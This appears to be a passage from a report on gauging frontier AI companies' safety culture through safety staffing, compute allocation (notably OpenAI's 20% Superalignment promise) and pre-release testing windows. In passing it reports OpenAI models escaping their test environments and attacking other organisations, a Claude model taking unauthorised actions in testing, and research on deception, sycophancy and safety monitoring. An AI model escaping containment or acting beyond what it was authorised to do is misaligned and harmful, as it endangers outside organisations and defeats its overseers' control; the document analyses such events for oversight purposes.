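Preparedness, the team that assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks, is the most confusing case. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson denied this and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. Both sides seem to agree that senior staff in different teams now divide the work, but they disagree about whether this still counts as a team. In April 2025, a spokesperson had already described preparedness work as spread over several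 teams.

By OpenAI's account, these changes moved safety staff around without reducing their number. Kokotajlo partly agrees about the Superalignment team. He told Goldman that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Counting only the members of named safety teams would have shown large losses, most of which may not have been real. But anyone relying on the company's account instead would have no way to check it.

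### Lost priority or shared work

Many critics think the reorganisations show safety losing priority. Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Critics of the 2026 merger argue that a safety team inside the research division has less power to delay a product than a separate one. A researcher who joins a product team gets a manager with product deadlines, and may gradually move to product work without anyone deciding to cut safety.

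Others think separate safety teams were a mistake from the start. When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, several safety experts told The Information that separating the team may have been a problem, because it can set safety researchers against everyone else. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the 2026 merger in a memo, saying it would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The Next Web adds that warnings sent to a central risk team can get filed and forgotten, while people inside the engineering teams can act on them.

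Chen's memo can support either view. He wrote, in a passage quoted by WIRED, that demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models faster and "release cycles have come down greatly". Bringing safety staff closer to development is a sensible response to a faster schedule, but a company that gave safety a higher priority might also have slowed the schedule.

Tracking the reassigned staff should help distinguish between the two explanations. If OpenAI has spread safety through the company, most of the people it moved should still be working mainly on safety a year later, and they should be able to delay a launch. If safety has lost priority, they should move to other work, leave, or be ignored.

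There is some evidence on whether OpenAI listens to its staff. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. A generous safety headcount could include these two employees, whether or not anyone acted on their warnings. But in August 2026, OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold. The company has not said who made that decision, so it is hard to know whether the reorganised safety staff were involved.

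There is more evidence about who left, and it fits somewhat better with the explanation that safety lost priority. The five people who led Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and safety systems have all left OpenAI, four of them around the time their team changed and one about six months later. Dylan Scandinaro, who ran Preparedness, stayed and now works on the implications of AI that improves itself. But Superalignment and AGI Readiness closed after their leaders had resigned, so the closures can't have caused those resignations. The staff below the leaders matter more for a headcount, and almost nothing is public about what they do now.

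### When AI does the research

Headcount has always been a stand-in for the amount of safety work a company does. It worked well enough when people did all the work and each could do roughly the same amount, but AI models now do a growing share of it.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about working with its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to gentic.news, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it. If that held for safety research, a company with 20 researchers who used such a model heavily would do as much as one with 80 who did not, though a headcount would put the second company far ahead. People are not very good at judging their own productivity, so the factor of four is uncertain, but there is much less doubt that output rose. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude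 had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

AI can also do some alignment research with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten known faults in models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to design a method for the same tests. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not help. The comparison probably overstates the agents' advantage, because the researchers had little time and could not revise their methods after seeing results. The study also covered only faults that public benchmarks already measure. For similar tasks,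 though, a company could add safety work by buying computing time instead of hiring.

Multiplying each company's headcount by a productivity factor would not correct for this if AI agents were less productive on safety work than on other work. Suppose that a model completes 60 of 100 ordinary research tasks but only 40 of 100 equally difficult safety tasks. A factor estimated from ordinary research would then overstate the model's safety output by half, and the company might not notice if the weak safety work looked convincing.

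People therefore still matter, but more for judging research than for producing it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from May 2026, argues that many tasks in alignment research are hard to supervise because they have no clear standard of success. Automated research on such tasks could contain systematic errors that both the agents and the humans miss, and the company would then be confident in a model that isn't safe. Anthropic has a milder version of this problem with ordinary software, where human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder.

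A small safety team used to mean that little safety work was getting done, but it may now mean that a lot gets done and nobody has time to check it. A company with a good safety culture should want enough qualified people to check the work, so headcount should still correlate with culture scores, though perhaps less closely than before. The total amount of safety research will depend more on how much computing power the company gives it.

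### Which count a culture score should track

The most useful staffing measure for checking a culture score is probably the number of people who spend most of their time on alignment research or dangerous-capability testing, divided by the number of technical staff. For the invented company, this gives 10%. The count should include people who direct and check AI agents doing this work, but the agents themselves belong under safety compute.

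This count leaves out safeguards and security staff because nearly every company has commercial reasons to hire them. They do real safety work, and an investigator should report their numbers separately, but a company with a weak culture and a billion users might have more of them than a careful company with few customers. Counting only alignment researchers would better measure what a company gives up for safety, but the numbers would be so small that a few resignations could change the ranking. It would also exclude evaluators, whose results are most likely to delay a launch.

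People who do safety work should be counted, whatever team they belong to. Under this rule, OpenAI's reorganisations would leave the headcount unchanged if the staff continued with similar work, and would lower it if they gradually moved into product development. The investigator would need to ask again after six months or a year, since a company can truthfully say on the day it merges teams that nobody has stopped working on safety.

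### Departures as a separate signal

A headcount doesn't show who has left. If 14 experienced researchers resign and the company hires 14 new graduates, the headcount stays the same. The resignations may still be informative about the company's safety culture, because safety staff know the company from the inside and often give up a well-paid job when they leave.

Some safety employees criticize the culture when they leave. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) covers the October 2026 resignation of David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches. Robinson argued that learning by trial and error guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that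 Robinson wants AI labs to run like nuclear plants.

Other departures are harder to interpret. That same month, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that one of them, Mikita Balesni, believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denies this. Losing three people barely changes a headcount, but the researchers fear that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals has discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. A survey of safety climate could test whether it has.

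An investigator should also compare the departure rate of safety staff with that of other technical staff. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several safety leaders who left that summer, but OpenAI's former chief operating officer and its chief revenue officer left in the same period. Robinson called himself one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years, which may mean that people leave OpenAI quickly, or only that most of the staff arrived recently. If 20% of safety staff and 11% of other technical staff leave in a year, the nine-percentage-point difference is the part that could reflect safety culture.

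Public resignations probably also influence the outside experts who grade companies, so departures and grades would partly match for that reason. Staff surveys have the opposite problem, because resignations can raise the score. Suppose 30 safety researchers rate management's commitment to safety on a four-point scale, and 16 give it a 3 while 14 give it a 2. The average is 2.53. If the 14 less satisfied researchers resign, the average rises to 3, although nobody has changed their mind and the culture may well have got worse. Anyone who surveys a company's safety staff should therefore find out how many left in the previous year and, if possible, send them the same questionnaire.

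## The share of computing power given to safety, and OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. This is probably still the best-known figure any frontier developer has given for safety. People who knew the work say OpenAI never came close to delivering it, while OpenAI says it is keeping the promise. Both can be literally true, because the promise can be read in ways that differ by a factor of forty. Anyone comparing safety compute share with a culture score has to resolve that kind of ambiguity first.

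### Why compute shows what a company values

An AI company's computing power, or compute, comes mostly from graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar specialised chips, which train and run its models. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, calls computing power OpenAI's main expense. A company that runs short can't add more quickly, because buying chips and building data centres takes months or years. Until then, any GPU time it gives to safety researchers is unavailable for products or training runs.

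*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two. Taking it from customers worsens service now but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays the next AI system, which gives safety researchers more time. It also gives competitors a chance to catch up, though Gan's model doesn't include this. Two companies could therefore report the same safety compute share after giving up different things. The one that cut capability research has probably made the bigger sacrifice, since most of these companies seem to care a great deal about staying ahead.

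Where the compute comes from may matter less for safety itself. If development at full speed had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, would cut this to 51% in Gan's baseline. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. These numbers depend on how Gan calibrated the model, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts.

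According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers with a new project could get "flex" compute (GPU time beyond their budget) if senior managers approved.

If Zohar and Luria are right, a researcher who loses GPU time to a product launch may well rate management lower in the next safety climate survey. Compute allocations also change faster than headcount, which makes them a sensitive but volatile measure. A single large training run could halve every other team's share for a quarter, so a yearly average would be more reliable.

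### What OpenAI promised

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced their new team at OpenAI in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They said the company would set aside "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for aligning AI systems much smarter than people.

A research team would not normally need that much, but this one planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a tweet from Leike saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

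Two details of the announcement became important later. Sutskever and Leike called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. They also said its work was in addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

### What the team received

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and the company rehired him after a staff revolt. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, left the board and, by Kahn's account, never returned to work. He formally left the company in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people still on their team that it was closing the team and moving them elsewhere. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

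A few days later, Kahn published the accounts of half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. All of them said OpenAI had never given the team anything close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. Managers had routinely refused the team's requests for compute beyond its budget, even though that budget was far below the promised level. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions. The team still produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

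The refusals are hard to interpret because researchers at any AI company probably ask for more GPUs than it has, and Kahn gives no refusal rate for OpenAI's other teams. If managers turned down 80% of Superalignment's requests and 40% of everyone else's, safety had a low priority, but if they turned down 80% of everyone's, safety did no worse than the rest. An investigator with access to a company's records could compare refusal rates quite easily, without defining or measuring the company's total compute.

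Kahn's sources gave different accounts of the shortage's timing. Five said it got worse after the board crisis, and one said it had existed from the beginning. Both accounts could be true. Sources also told Kahn that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win compute for it. The timing matters for judging OpenAI's culture. If the shortage was there from the start, managers never acted on a priority they had just announced. If it came mainly from Sutskever's fall, the research had depended on one powerful advocate. Neither fits a strong safety culture very well, because safety research shouldn't need a co-founder to argue for it if everyone already assumes it is important.

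### OpenAI's reply

In a July 2024 letter to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices, five US senators asked whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what the actual percentage was (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). NDTV (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. Because the senators had asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, Kwon could answer yes without giving the percentage.

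Kwon added in the letter that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Critics objected that this changed the promise. The 2023 announcement supports OpenAI on one point, because Sutskever and Leike promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to work on it. But they listed the safety of current models separately, so counting the compute that stops ChatGPT from giving harmful answers would go well beyond the promise's wording. It would also be odd if the team that was the company's main bet on superintelligence alignment had received only a small share of the compute promised for it.

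In 2026, Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation put the team's share of OpenAI's compute at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. The team had about 3% of the staff, based on the 770 employees OpenAI had in late 2023, so it seems to have received less compute than its size would suggest. That comparison is a little unfair, because much of an AI company's compute serves customers rather than researchers. If half of OpenAI's compute served customers, 1–2% of the total would be 2–4% of the rest.

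Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026. Sutskever testified, and Musk's lawyers also cited testimony from Murati. The trial might have cleared up who refused the GPUs and why, but much of the questioning described in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) was about Altman's credibility. No compute figures seem to have come out of the trial.

### How much 20% is

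One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Many outsiders interpreted the promise more generously, as a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would ever use. The South China Morning Post ran a headline to that effect in 2023, and the senators wrote of "20 percent of its computing resources".

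Safety's share soon differs widely between these readings because AI companies add compute so fast. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of yearly capacity in 2023 and tripled it each year, to 300 in 2024, 900 in 2025 and 2,700 in 2026. The table shows safety's share of each year's total under four readings of the promise.

| Reading of the promise | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
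| A fifth of all compute as it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 units |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 units |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 units |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 units |

The company has 4,000 units over the four years, so even setting aside 20 units every year would give safety only 2% of them. If the company had set nothing aside before 2026, it could still deliver all 20 units of the least generous readings that year by letting safety researchers use its entire fleet for less than three days. OpenAI's four years run until July 2027, so on a literal reading it may still have time to keep the promise.

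The tripling is an assumption. If computing power doubled each year instead, 20 units would be 2.5% of the total in 2026, not 0.7%. "Secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. If the company had already signed contracts for all 300 units for 2024, a fifth would be 60 units that year, not 20.

The reported 1–2% therefore isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI was keeping its promise unless we also know the year and the total capacity it refers to. If it refers to 2023's capacity, the team had 1 or 2 units, less than half of the 5 units a year it was due. If it refers to 2024's capacity, the team had 3 to 6 units, and OpenAI was roughly on schedule to deliver 5 units a year.

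A team's share of chips can overstate its share of compute if the team has older hardware. Suppose a company has 100 chips, and half are new and do three times as much work as the old ones. The 50 old chips then supply 50 units of compute and the 50 new ones supply 150. A team with two old chips has 2% of the chips but only 1% of the compute. Investigators should weight chips by speed before they calculate a share.

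The schedule matters as well as the total. Delaying most of the compute until the fourth year is probably the worst option for safety, because a useful result can help with every later model. In Gan's baseline, compute that moves from customers to safety research should move early.

### Level, trend and promises

The Superalignment case mixes together the share of compute that safety gets, whether that share is rising, and whether the company keeps its promises. A company can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Suppose one company promises 20% and gives 8%, the same as the year before. A second promises nothing and raises its share from 1% to 3%. A third promises 2% and gives 2%. The first gives safety the largest share, the second is raising its share fastest, and only the third has kept a promise.

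A culture score should mainly predict how large a share of compute safety gets at a given time, since that is what managers are giving up. By this measure, the reports about Superalignment look bad for OpenAI, though they cover only one team, and other teams may have used compute for the same problem.

The trend in safety's share of compute should track changes in the culture score rather than its level, since a company with a poor culture that starts to improve will have a low but rising share. Growth can also make the trend misleading. If a safety team's compute doubles every year while the company's triples, the team's share falls from 6% to 2.7% in two years, even though its compute has quadrupled. Whether this is neglect depends on how much compute safety research needs. That need probably grows with the company, because larger models take more compute to test, but some alignment research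 works well enough on small models.

Promise-keeping is a different kind of evidence, because it reflects honesty and planning as well as the priority of safety. Ranking companies by kept promises would also favor those that promise nothing. Still, a gap between promise and practice is evidence about culture, because it separates what Schein called espoused values from what managers do, and staff see it firsthand. A climate survey could ask them whether management gives safety work the resources it has announced.

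The pledge also shows why a public promise may be a weaker signal than it looks. CSET's idea of "tying hands" requires the sender to lose something by backing out. OpenAI set no yearly amount, no method of calculation and no date before 2027 on which anyone could declare the promise broken. Its reputation did suffer somewhat, but through leaks and resignations that no one could have counted on.

Salib went further in 2024 and argued that the best explanation for the whole episode was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. He rejected the possibility that the team had simply become unnecessary, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to other well-paid research at the company but chose to leave. This is a reasonable argument about what Sutskever and Leike believed, but it is less convincing about the company. OpenAI's managers may have thought that the same research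 would go better in other teams, or that the GPUs would do more for safety if they were used to test current models. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said something like this after Leike resigned, when they called for a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing.

### Research that also improves products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of safety research that turned out to be good for business. People rate a model's answers, and the company trains the model to produce answers they would rate highly. Sutskever and Leike listed the method among OpenAI's existing alignment techniques. Salib notes that Leike co-invented it and that it gets credit for making language models useful as chatbots.

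If a company counts such training as safety work, its safety share can rise a lot without the company giving anything up. Suppose the training takes 15% of all compute, and everything else that could count as safety work takes 5%. The company could announce that it devotes 20% of its compute to safety, though it would have done three quarters of that work for its products anyway.

The automated researcher that OpenAI wanted to build in 2023 raises the same problem on a larger scale. An AI system that can do alignment research as well as a person can probably do other AI research too. The compute used to build it would count as safety compute because of its stated purpose, but it would probably also advance capabilities.

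A fairly good rule is to count a job as safety compute only if the company would not run it for profit alone. This is the same idea as voluntary spending in construction. Someone has to guess what a purely commercial company would do, though, and a company judging its own jobs will probably guess in its own favour. The rule also leaves out work that makes models safer but that the company would do for profit anyway. That omission is acceptable when checking a culture score, because the score is supposed to reflect priorities and not the total amount of safety produced. Someone estimating how dangerous a model is should count all the work that makes it safer.

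*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. It defines capability research rather than safety research, and puts safety in the remainder, which it calls non-capabilities research. In its example, if a company trains on data from serving its customers, the compute used to produce that data is added to the capability total. A company that wanted to look careful would then have to show that a job does not improve its models, which is harder than showing that the job is related to safety.

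Gan finds that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability, presumably because such work makes the next dangerous model safer but also brings it closer. A promise like OpenAI's is therefore a fairly low-risk precaution if the compute goes to pure safety research, but a riskier one if it goes to an automated researcher.

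### Choosing the denominator

Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with an invented disclosure. The company in it spends 64% of its compute on capability research, 4% on non-capabilities research, 4% on classifiers that guard against misuse and 19% on serving customers, and leaves 7% idle. Even if all the non-capabilities research is safety research, these figures support several different safety shares:

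| What counts as safety | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities research | All compute | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research | Research compute | 5.9% |
| Non-capabilities research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Non-capabilities research and misuse classifiers | Research compute plus classifiers | 11.1% |

Research compute is probably the better denominator for checking a culture score. A company with a billion users needs far more compute to serve them than one with a million, which lowers its safety share of all compute even if its researchers have the same priorities. The numerator closest to the recommended headcount is compute for alignment research and dangerous-capability testing, including compute used by AI agents doing this work. An investigator should report compute for classifiers separately, as with safeguards staff. A longer version of the proposal,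 which Dean and Larsen (2026) published under the same title, would have companies log each job's GPU type, GPU-hours, model and data. An investigator could use this log to calculate all four shares and see whether the ranking of companies depends on which share is used.

The denominator also matters for the best-known proposal on safety spending. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) calls on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. In Larsen and Dean's example, research takes 68% of all compute, so a third of research compute would be 22.7% of the total. If OpenAI promised a fifth of all its compute, that would be 29% of research compute, nearly the same as the one-third target. If it meant 5 units a year, the promise would be about a hundredth of that target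 by 2026 in the tripling example.

Bengio and co-authors' one-third target applies to research budgets, though, which also cover salaries. Suppose a company spends $70 of every $100 in its research budget on compute and $30 on people. It could reach a third by spending $20 on safety staff and $13.30 on their compute, which is 19% of its research compute. The target also covers "ethical use", which includes much more than superintelligence alignment, so a company could meet it and still give less to long-term safety than OpenAI appeared to promise. The one-third figure seems to be a judgement about urgency rather than the result of a calculation. This doesn't affect its use in checking a culture score, because a correlation requires differences between companies, not a correct target.

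### Figures from 2026

No other leading developer seems to have published the share of its compute that goes to safety. Larsen and Dean had to invent a disclosure, which suggests how little real data exists. The closest recent figures also come from OpenAI. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* covers the company's response to the escape of its models in July 2026 and to signs in August that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities. The company paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and expanded its monitoring of the riskiest work.

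OpenAI's new monitoring introduced a second 20% figure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, explains that the system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gives the same figure but wrongly treats it as a fifth of a whole computing cluster. Even if OpenAI monitored everything, the monitors would use 20 units for every 100 units of other work, or a sixth of the combined total. If it monitored a quarter of its work, they would use 5 units for every 100, or 4.8% of the total. Nobody outside the company knows how much of its work the system covers, so the overhead can't be converted into a safety compute share.

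OpenAI's spending on the monitoring is also reactive, so it is weaker evidence about the company's culture than the same monitoring would have been a year earlier. OpenAI does deserve some credit for accepting a delay to its most valuable models and for absorbing the cost of the monitoring, which it says it won't pass on to customers.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the pause as a shift of resources towards safety. OpenAI's allocation figures only partly support this. In the week after the company moved Astra into more secure environments, GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Some of the freed GPUs probably went to safety work, because OpenAI was running smaller training jobs and evaluations to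 test its safeguards. Others may have gone to ordinary product research, which would not increase the safety share.

A pause in training can raise safety's share of compute without any additional safety work. If a company uses 5 of its 100 units of compute for safety and leaves 20 training units idle, safety's share of the compute in use rises from 5% to 6.25%. Dividing by available compute avoids this.

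The allocation figures show that OpenAI can track where its GPUs go, week by week and to a tenth of a percent. Sorting GPUs by purpose is harder than sorting them by model, because someone has to decide what each job is for. But with such records, OpenAI could publish a rough estimate of the share used for safety, along with its definition of safety compute, and could have told the senators in 2024 how much of the 20% it had delivered.

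## How long models are tested before release

Outsiders know more about pre-launch testing time than about safety staffing or compute, because the organisations that test AI models sometimes publish how long they had. The figures range from six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 to less than a week for some models released in 2025. They don't all measure the same thing, and the same launch can look careful or rushed depending on the date from which testing time is counted.

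### Four clocks

While a company trains a model, it saves intermediate versions called checkpoints, and different people test different ones. "Testing time" can therefore refer to at least four periods.

| Clock | Starts | Stops | Weakness as a sign of culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-to-release gap | End of training | Public release | Includes time spent on pricing, marketing and product design |
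| Testing window | A tester's first access to any version | Public release | Can start with a version very unlike the final one |
| Final-version testing | First test of the version that customers will get | Public release | Ignores useful tests on earlier versions |
| Internal-use delay | First working version | Wide use by the company's own staff | Outsiders can rarely see it |

The testing window is the easiest figure for external evaluators (outside organisations that test a company's models) to report. They know when they got access, and the release date is public. They may not know when training ended or how much the model changed after they tested it.

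The internal-use delay matters because a model can do damage before any customer has it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help, made this point in its 2025 report on GPT-5. OpenAI's models escaped during the company's own tests in July 2026. A long wait before public release does not prevent such an accident if the company is already running the model with weak controls.

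Two accurate figures for how long a model was tested before launch can differ by a factor of ten, depending on which tests are counted. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in mid-May 2024, is an example. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who try to make a model misbehave, had access to successive versions from early March to late June. That gave them about ten weeks before the launch and another six weeks after it, when OpenAI was still holding back some of the model's multimedia features. The company's tests for catastrophic risks took one week.

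### The week before GPT-4o

The one-week figure comes from a Washington Post investigation in July 2024. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for assessing catastrophic risks. Three people familiar with the launch said members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

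An anonymous representative of the preparedness team told the Post that one week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had spent weeks preparing. It had done dry runs, booked human evaluators in several cities for hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned OpenAI's safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

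The team finished its tests, and OpenAI had also run evaluations throughout training. Its advisers rated GPT-4o as borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk for everything else. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass. So the story is weak evidence that OpenAI released something dangerous. It is better evidence about the company's priorities, because managers chose the release date first and the testers had to fit their work to it.

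The fallback plan is probably the most informative detail. In April, the representative and company leaders agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution for the public, but it also meant that a bad result would change the model without delaying the launch.

### From six months to days

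The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the story, attributes this claim to eight people familiar with the matter. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* adds that testers of o3, a model OpenAI was about to launch, might have less than a week. Testers of GPT-4 had up to six months, and they found dangerous capabilities two months in. They would have had to work almost nine times as fast to find them within a week.

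City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the change "reckless". Windows Central quotes the same tester as saying testing was more thorough when the technology was less important.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two complaints besides the number of days allowed for testing. OpenAI had promised to test whether someone could misuse its models to make biological weapons, which involves giving a model extra training on specialised data to see how dangerous it can become. According to the Financial Times, the company had done this only with older and less capable models. A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested checkpoints instead of the model it released.

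OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson referred the newsletter Obsolete to the updated Preparedness Framework when it asked about the story. In these replies, OpenAI disputed that testing had become worse but did not deny that it had become shorter.

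The two figures are still hard to compare directly, because "up to six months" is a maximum for GPT-4, while "less than a week" describes the testers who had the least time with o3. Some outsiders may have had o3 for much longer. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 to explore the company's next frontier models. Anyone who got o3 soon afterwards could have had it for about three months before its April release, though OpenAI said this programme was no replacement for formal testing.

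### Access periods since GPT-4

Figures from evaluators are more reliable than figures from anonymous sources, but there are fewer of them. METR has published its access periods for some OpenAI models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) collects other access periods from system cards and compares them with the 20 business days that a European code of practice gives as appropriate for most evaluations. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which a government institute had no access.

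| Release | Model | Tester | Access before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Testers in general | Up to six months | Windows Central, from the Financial Times |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Over 100 outside red teamers | About ten weeks, on successive versions | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week for the main tests | Sun Journal, from the Washington Post |
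| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | One week, on an earlier checkpoint | METR |
| April 2025 | o3 | Staff and outside groups | Days, for some testers | Windows Central, from the Financial Times |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | External evaluators | One week | Charnock and colleagues |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Four weeks | METR |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
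| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Length not stated; included the final version | METR |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AI Security Institute | None | Ticong |

Testing windows have grown as well as shrunk. METR had four times as long to test GPT-5 as it had to test GPT-4.5 six months earlier. OpenAI may have been responding to criticism in the Financial Times story, which came out between the two launches, or it may have decided that a more important model needed more testing.

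The Anthropic rows don't fit well with the prediction that better culture scores go with longer testing. Anthropic has the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, yet its external evaluators had a week or less with each of two Sonnet models in 2025, while METR had four weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship while the Sonnet models were mid-tier, and the grades came out about a year after these launches.

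The entry for Mythos 5.1 depends on which tester is counted. Anthropic reports that METR tested Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted sibling, Fable 5.1, but the UK institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release. Neither Anthropic nor the institute has explained why. The institute had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, and reported that the model took unauthorised actions. In 2025, Anthropic had also given government researchers versions from several stages of development and used their findings to improve its defences. A single number for Anthropic's testing window would have to be an average, a maximum or a minimum across testers, and these would give very different results.

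### Launches delayed, restricted or cancelled in 2026

Several companies held models back in 2026, which makes testing time harder to measure because the release date is no longer clear. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. The testing period for Mythos Preview ended in April if release means giving the model to the first outside users, but had not ended if it means general release.

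OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government had asked for this limited release. The restriction may have been good for safety, but it is weak evidence of OpenAI's culture because a company with a poor safety culture might also have complied.

GPT-6 Astra is a better test because OpenAI had at least 27 days to deal with a known danger. It determined on 7 August that the model might have critical hacking abilities, and released it on 3 September. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the launch because of these abilities and then released the model in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes new steps before wide internal use. Astra first had to pass alignment tests, and then only some staff could use it as a coding agent for an initial period, whose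 length the card doesn't give.

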